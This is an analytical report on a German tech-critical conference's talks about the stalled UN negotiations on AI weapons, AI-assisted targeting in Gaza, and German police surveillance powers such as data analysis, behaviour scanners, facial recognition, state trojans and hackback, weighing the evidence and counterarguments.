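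But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block anything. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft changed on the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning on 21 November, it still told states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, also reports that states got two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord, with no commitment to binding rules.

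After more than a decade of talks, states agreed to draft a text, but the negotiations on a binding treaty that Menninger had hoped for have not begun. Ziegler records that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a "significant step forward". Løvold quotes Schwarz, who called the outcome a "damp squib". Russia and the United States can still veto a binding treaty in 2028, so it may have to come from another forum.

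Even a binding treaty might not cover AI target selection. Rohrbach (2026) reported in *Maschine am Abzug* that an earlier draft from the CCW's expert group had required a human to check targets generated by AI. In September, delegates removed that requirement, along with references to ethics and human rights. The requirement was the part of the draft most relevant to the slam's other talk on war.

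### Rehak's argument about AI targeting

Rehak called his contribution *Schrödingers KI mit Todesfolge* (roughly "Schrödinger's AI, with fatal consequences"), after the cat in the physicist's thought experiment that is both alive and dead. In the abstract he refers to the war as the "Gaza genocide", a charge that Israel rejects. His argument has four steps:

1. Armies that select targets with AI speak of "targeted killings" and "precision strikes", which justifies using the AI.
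2. When civilians die, the same systems count as inexact statistical black boxes, so the deaths look like exceptions and errors.
3. A system can't be both exact and inexact.
4. "AI" is therefore apparently a deliberately ambiguous term that serves both purposes.

As stated, the third step fails because a bomb can precisely hit a wrongly chosen target. Suppose software marks 1,000 people as fighters and is wrong about 10% of them. Then 100 of them are wrong targets, however precisely the bombs land.

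The fourth step also needs evidence that the same people say both things. Critics describe AI as a black box at least as readily as armies do, and Lück and Schwarz both did so when criticising military AI. Israel defends its systems less by their precision than by saying that the software only organises information and people make the decisions. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel says that a human operator must always approve lethal action, and has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites a military statement that analysts verify whether each target meets the criteria of international law and internal directives.

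Rehak has a better argument, which he made at greater length in an online talk in May 2026. Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz's *Bericht* (2026), a German data protection association's report of the evening, describes how he thinks the procedure works. Lavender gives people in Gaza a score for how likely they are to be militants. The army sets how many civilian deaths it will accept for "junior" and "senior" targets. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", indicates when a target is probably at home with their family. Locations sometimes come from triangulation instead of GPS. If this account is right, even the bombs are not especially precise, because the army uses cheaper, less precise ones on junior targets.

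Rehak also said that on days when the system found no enemies, someone lowered the score needed to become a target. In his view, the errors are part of how the system works, not regrettable exceptions. This conclusion doesn't depend on the supposed contradiction, because a commander who knows that about a tenth of the names are wrong and approves thousands of them can foresee that wrongly listed people will die, even without knowing which names are wrong.

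The evidence is serious but narrow. Karner (2024) explains in *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* that the main report on Lavender came from +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and relied on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence. Those sources may be right, but outsiders can't check the error rate or how often anyone lowered the threshold. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

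The two sides mostly disagree about how effective the human check is. Rohrbach repeats the report that soldiers spent only 20 seconds on a target and regularly checked only whether the person was male. Israel says a human approved every strike, but that person may still have had no chance to notice a mistake. If the 20-second figure is accurate, Israel's main defence is weak.

Rehak's strongest claim, that producing civilian harm is the "actual goal" of such systems, goes beyond this evidence. It comes from *AI as moral red herring in warfare* (Rehak, 2026), an abstract for another event. Accepting foreseeable deaths can be a war crime, but it isn't the same as intending them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the less sweeping explanation that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. That would also explain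 the short checks and the cheap bombs.

### Faster and better decisions

Proponents of military AI argue that it helps people decide faster and better. According to Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, they expect quicker data processing and pattern recognition to reduce human error and limit harm to civilians. The argument has some merit, since a tired analyst with too many reports makes mistakes, and an automatic missile defence can save civilians when no person could react in time.

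The speakers reply that speed tends to cancel out the benefit. Lück wants to preserve the delay in which people can stop an escalation, Schwarz doubts that anyone can exercise control within seconds, and Rehak sees the 20-second check as little more than routine approval of the machine's suggestions. They are right that faster does not necessarily mean better, since an army could use the time software saves to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

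The number of targets can matter more than the error rate. If analysts working without AI choose 200 targets with a 20% error rate, they wrongly mark 40 people. Software that halves the error rate but produces 1,000 targets wrongly marks 100. Its defenders could truthfully call it twice as accurate, even though it would put more innocent people on the list.

None of this shows that AI must make targeting worse. An army that kept the number of strikes constant and gave its analysts an hour for each might well kill fewer civilians with AI than without it. To support a claim that it had done so, the army would have to disclose its error rates, the number of targets and the time people spent on each approval. A log like the one in Altmann's Glass Box could record the last two.

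## Police and state surveillance

On the evening of 30 October 2026, Constanze Kurz, who moderated the 2018 panel and sits on FIfF's advisory board, gave a keynote on surveillance by the German state. In the abstract of *Jetzt einsatzbereit* (roughly "Now ready for use"; Kurz, 2026), she wrote that police forces and intelligence services were arming themselves digitally, almost silently, while everyone else was still talking about tech bros and their superintelligences.

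Kurz said the federal states had allowed their police to use automated data analysis, behaviour scanners, remote biometric identification and more state trojans, which are spyware that police secretly install on someone's device. Kurz also said that, at federal level, the intelligence services were about to gain powers and the hackback, a counter-attack by the state on an attacker's computers, was almost settled.

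The schedule entry has no video link, but any recording should be in the fiffkon26 folder on media.ccc.de. The four-sentence abstract lists the five powers but gives hardly any argument. There is a longer talk on one of them. According to the CCC's streaming schedule, *39C3*, Kurz and the lawyer Franziska Görlitz spoke for an hour at the CCC's congress in December 2025 about Palantir, an American company whose analysis software some German police forces use.

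"Without a sound" is only half right. In May, *Man kann Kameras auch kaputtmachen* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) described a rally of about 100 people in a Berlin park, football fans in Kiel organising against their state's police bill, and similar groups in Thuringia, Saxony and Lower Saxony. Schwarzbeck also wrote that the build-up had been largely quiet until then. The Bundestag scheduled only half an hour of debate before its vote on the law that covers hackback, according to *Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (Hausding, 2026).

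### Automated data analysis

Police keep case files, reports, phone records and vehicle data in separate systems. Automated data analysis searches them together and shows links, for instance that two suspects have used the same car. A wrong or outdated entry then turns up in far more searches. Correct entries can mislead too, because the databases include data on victims, witnesses and people who share an address with a suspect.

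The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the method on 16 February 2023, in a case about the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse already had such a system, hessenDATA, which runs on Palantir's software. The court did not forbid these systems, but it held that linking data is a further intrusion beyond collecting them, because it can produce new knowledge about a person. How serious the intrusion is depends on the type and amount of data the police may enter and on what the software may do with them. The police may carry out far-reaching analysis only if there is a sufficiently concrete danger to something especially important, such as a person's life.

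Both laws set the threshold too low. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own. Other legislatures could learn from the judgment roughly how to write a constitutional law. By May 2026 several states were legalising this kind of analysis, according to Schwarzbeck.

Kurz (2026), in *Verfassungswidrig und gefährlich*, reported in September that the interior ministry wanted to let the foreign and domestic intelligence services carry out far more automated analysis, in secret and across agencies. The Humanistische Union, a civil rights group, called the reform unconstitutional and dangerous and demanded its rejection. The court has not ruled on the plans, so calling them unconstitutional is a prediction. But secrecy does make mistakes harder to correct, because a person whom the police wrongly connect to a crime may find out at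 trial, whereas someone in an intelligence file may never find out.

### Behaviour scanners

A behaviour scanner sorts people's movements in live video into categories and alerts an officer when a movement, such as a punch, looks suspicious. It can mistake a hug or a game for a fight, but vague categories are a bigger problem. In the announcement of *Anonymität 404* (Kurz, 2026), a talk for young programmers, Kurz gave "aimless walking around" and "repeated appearance" as behaviour that can trigger such a system. Software could recognise both correctly and still mostly flag homeless people.

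According to Schwarzbeck, nine of the sixteen states had allowed their police to use behaviour scanners or planned to in May 2026, but only Mannheim and Hamburg were using them. State police laws provide the legal basis, and they are changing quickly. On 24 June, for example, the CDU, SPD and BSW voted a police law with far-reaching surveillance powers through Saxony's parliament (Pitz 2026, *Landtag ermöglicht massive Überwachung in Sachsen*).

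The main technical difficulty is that real incidents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 real incidents occur. If the software detects 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless passers-by, the police get 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

How much harm the false alerts do depends on how police respond to them. If an officer needs ten seconds to look at each alert, 1,000 false ones take less than three hours, which may be acceptable to a police force. It is much worse if patrols search people because of an alert, or if officers get so used to false alarms that they ignore the nine real ones. If the false alarm rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, there would be about 10 false alerts, and almost half of all alerts would be real. A police force that wants to defend its scanner should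 publish the number of alerts per day and how many were correct, because a detection rate of 90% doesn't show how many alerts are false.

### What happens to the footage in Berlin

Berlin has been building a system of this kind since September 2026. *Die überwachte Stadt als Datenschatz?* (Jakobs, 2026), a post for the liberal internet policy association LOAD, goes through the city government's answers to questions from the Left party. The pilot begins at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in Kreuzberg, followed by Warschauer Brücke and other places. The software is supposed to recognise patterns such as physical fights, but the cameras record everything continuously. The police normally delete the footage after a month unless they need it, for example to prosecute a crime.

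The police may also use selected recordings to test and retrain the software. People can end up in the training data without being suspects or doing anything conspicuous. The city government promises "effectively or irreversibly anonymised" data, but section 42d of Berlin's police law lets the police skip anonymisation if it would defeat the purpose of the training or take disproportionate effort. Jakobs argues that this will often be the case, because software needs to learn from posture, movement and the distances between people to recognise behaviour. This is a good objection, because the exception covers the situation in which people would most need the rule.

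Jakobs also expects bias. The recordings come from places the police classify as crime-ridden, where officers check people more often and so find more offences. The same section of the law forbids discriminatory algorithms, but a statistical system can't guarantee that it won't discriminate. The danger is probably smaller for a label like "punching", which people can check against the video, than for "aimless walking around", which is a judgement about who belongs in a place.

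### Remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification compares faces, or other physical features, in a video with a list of wanted people and reports likely matches. Police can run it live or search recordings afterwards. It sometimes misses people on the list and sometimes matches strangers who look like them.

The best-known German test of facial recognition was a federal police trial with volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. The interior ministry reported an average hit rate above 80% and a false match rate below 0.1%. That false match rate is much lower than in the illustration above, but 100,000 travellers a day could still produce up to 100 false matches. Unlike wanted people, the volunteers also had no reason to hide their faces.

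In 2020, FIfF and its partners called for a ban on face recognition in response to the ministry's plan to use it at 135 railway stations and 14 airports. They objected to discrimination, the danger to democracy, the scope for abuse, false matches and how easily people could evade the system. Better software reduces false matches but makes abuse more attractive, because a government that wants to know who went to a demonstration needs a system that identifies people reliably.

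The EU's AI Act has restricted live identification since February 2025. It prohibits the police from using it in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions:

- a targeted search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- the prevention of a specific and imminent threat to life or of a terrorist attack
- the search for suspects in certain serious crimes

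Even then, a national law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve it beforehand. The rules for searching recordings afterwards are looser. The act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. This could be a problem for the states, because police probably could not search the whole internet for a face without such a database. Schleswig-Holstein's bill, which its parliament first debated on 6 May 2026, provides for both live face recognition and a face search engine, according to Schwarzbeck.

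The act's ban on live identification does not cover behaviour scanners that don't identify people. A state could therefore introduce a scanner first and link it to face recognition later, when one of the ban's exceptions applies. Data analysis would then add what the police already know about the person identified. Schleswig-Holstein wants all of these powers in one law, so it makes sense to judge them together.

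### Clothing instead of people

A related technique, person re-identification, follows someone from one camera to the next by general appearance. *Questioning the Effectiveness of Person Re-Identification Datasets* (Wrobel, 2026) summarises a study by Pranav A at the University of Hamburg. Researchers often build the training data for this technique from surveillance footage of students, shoppers and pedestrians who never consented, and defend this by saying the data make the models useful. Pranav A tested that claim with eight model architectures and three pedestrian-tracking benchmarks. Training on the surveillance data brought no improvement over a general image model, even after combining five datasets.

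The models mainly learned to recognise the colour of people's clothes. They produced three to five times as many false matches when different people wore the same colour. That would be a serious fault at a demonstration where everyone wears black, or outside a football stadium.

In *Resisting Surveillance AI* (Pranav A, 2026), a 15-minute talk at a Berlin hacker event on 29 November, Pranav A called replicated surveillance systems "highly error-prone" and cited this study, written with Anne Lauscher. The study is strong evidence against collecting the datasets, but weaker evidence that tracking doesn't work, because the general model did just as well without them. It also didn't test the products that German police buy, or any behaviour scanners. Anyone who wants to train police software on footage of passers-by should still first show that the footage helps.

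### State trojans and hackback

A state trojan copies data from a phone or computer, often messages that encryption would make unreadable if they were intercepted on the network. It can collect far more than investigators need, including the private messages of everyone who writes to the suspect. Software that can read a device may also be able to change its data, which makes the evidence easier to dispute.

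Since 2017, Germany's code of criminal procedure has allowed investigators to use trojans to intercept current communication on a device or search the whole device. In June 2025 the Constitutional Court struck down interception for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. It also objected that the provision on full searches did not name one of the fundamental rights it restricted, but left the provision in force until parliament replaces it. The court let stand a separate power in North Rhine-Westphalia to use trojans to prevent crimes.

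In a hackback, an agency uses technical traces of an attack to decide which computer is responsible, then interferes with that computer. The most dangerous mistake is to pick the wrong one. Attackers often work through hijacked machines, so the traces may lead to a computer belonging to a hospital that knows nothing about the attack.

Kurz's forecast on this point came true within three weeks. On 12 November the Bundestag voted to give the security agencies a legal mandate for "active cyber defence", according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag gibt Sicherheitsbehörden neue Cyberabwehr-Befugnisse* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the states, approved the law on 20 November, as reported in dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026). The law then needed only the president's signature and publication. The agencies that benefit are the Federal Office for Information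 Security, the Federal Criminal Police Office and the federal police, according to the Bundesregierung's *Mehr Sicherheit im Internet*.

The government avoids the word "hackback" and speaks of "active defence", which doesn't mean quite the same thing. Active defence also includes diverting harmful traffic, which is much milder than disabling a server abroad. The ban on offensive cyberweapons in FIfF's memorandum would cover the harsher kind of hackback, but not a trojan that only reads messages.

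Trojans and hackbacks both often depend on software flaws that the maker hasn't fixed, so an agency that wants to use a flaw has a reason not to report it. This puts everybody at risk, because criminals can find and use the same flaw.

### The case for the tools

Interior ministers mostly base their arguments on particular threats. Federal interior minister Alexander Dobrindt said Germany needed new ways to fight cyberattacks, and dpa's *Dobrindt wirbt für mehr Wehrhaftigkeit gegen Cyberattacken* (2026) mentions recent attacks on supermarket cooling systems. In Schleswig-Holstein, knife attacks were the justification for more surveillance.

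There are also reasonable general arguments for these systems. No officer can watch dozens of screens at once, and noticing a fight a minute earlier may mean fewer injuries. Data analysis works mainly with information the police already hold, and in an emergency it could take them days to search every database by hand. The Constitutional Court accepted that making the police more effective against serious crime is a legitimate aim.

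Critics answer that the powers go far beyond the cases that justify them. Jan, one of the Kiel football fans, told Schwarzbeck that there were hardly any knife attacks in the city and that nobody would be able to take the powers back later. His first claim needs crime statistics to support it. His second is too absolute, because the court has struck down such powers before, although a lawsuit can take years. In *KI für alle*, Jennissen (2026) objects more broadly that the new laws would change investigations, put public space under surveillance and turn the internet into a police database.

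Some supporters also argue that automatic alerts improve privacy, since officers would need to look at the screens less often. This argument is weak in Berlin, because the cameras there store everything whether or not there is an alert.

### Companies and the state

At the 2019 congress, the speakers on surveillance worried more about companies. Arkadi Schelling, a mathematician who had once worked on location-based advertising, led a working group on surveillance capitalism, the business of making money from data about people's behaviour. According to Schelling's report in FIfF's journal, about 30 people tried out psychometric profiling, which infers personality traits from online behaviour to influence people. They predicted traits from Facebook likes and tailored political messages to target groups. About ten stayed for a longer discussion, mainly about whether profiling worked or was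 just good marketing. The same question applies to police software. In a second study that Pranav A cites, a fifth of the start-ups examined in Germany were working on surveillance or deception.

In *Technologiekritik als Herrschaftskritik* (Capulcu, 2020), "criticism of technology as criticism of domination", the collective Capulcu argued that a few companies in Silicon Valley and China now shape society more than governments do. Citizens have at least some influence over a state, but users of a platform can only accept its terms or leave, and they may lose their friends if they leave. Capulcu's main example was health, where sixteen German insurers had backed Vivy, an app that stores medical records and rates people's fitness and diet. Two days after its launch, security experts found that it passed data to third parties.

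Capulcu dismissed the conclusion that the state should step in as a "reformist short circuit" and welcomed the state's declining influence in many areas. Public ownership of the platforms would not satisfy them either, because they reject the measuring and steering of people as such. To support this, they cited Herbert Marcuse's argument that technology is already domination before anyone uses it, but they attributed it to Max Weber. The passage comes from an essay Marcuse wrote about Weber.

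Kurz, by contrast, criticizes the state. A company can manipulate its users or shut them out, but it can't arrest them, and people can't opt out of policing as they can close an account. However, the state is bound by a constitution, and people can take it to court or vote out the government. Its critics can therefore make specific demands, such as a higher legal threshold or the rejection of a bill, and they sometimes win, as the rulings of 2023 and 2025 show. Capulcu makes no comparable demand, and their claim that the state is losing influence is hard to reconcile with the police laws of 2026.

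They were more perceptive about how state and private players work together. Capulcu wrote that the supposed rivalry between them often ends in a joint drive for modernisation. *EU weitet Meeresüberwachung mit Drohnen aus* (Monroy 2020), the printed version of another 2019 contribution, gives an example. The European Maritime Safety Agency was flying drones for six EU countries and Iceland. It shared its data with the border agency Frontex and the EU's fisheries control agency, and together the three coordinated about 300 civilian and military authorities. The Israeli arms company Elbit Systems supplied the long-range drone in Iceland through a Portuguese operator, under a contract that the *Times of Israel* put at 59 million euros over two years.

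Monroy's article mostly reports rather than argues, and it does not discuss AI. The drones it describes looked for oil spills, sulphur emissions, illegal fishing, smugglers and irregular migrants, and could help with sea rescue on request. Few people would object to catching a ship that pollutes the Baltic, but once the drones are flying, border police can use them too.

Berlin's law lets contractors keep using the trained models for their own purposes if the police or fire brigade consents and nobody can recover the training data from the models. People who cross Kottbusser Tor may therefore help improve a commercial product even though, unlike Vivy's users, they never installed an app.
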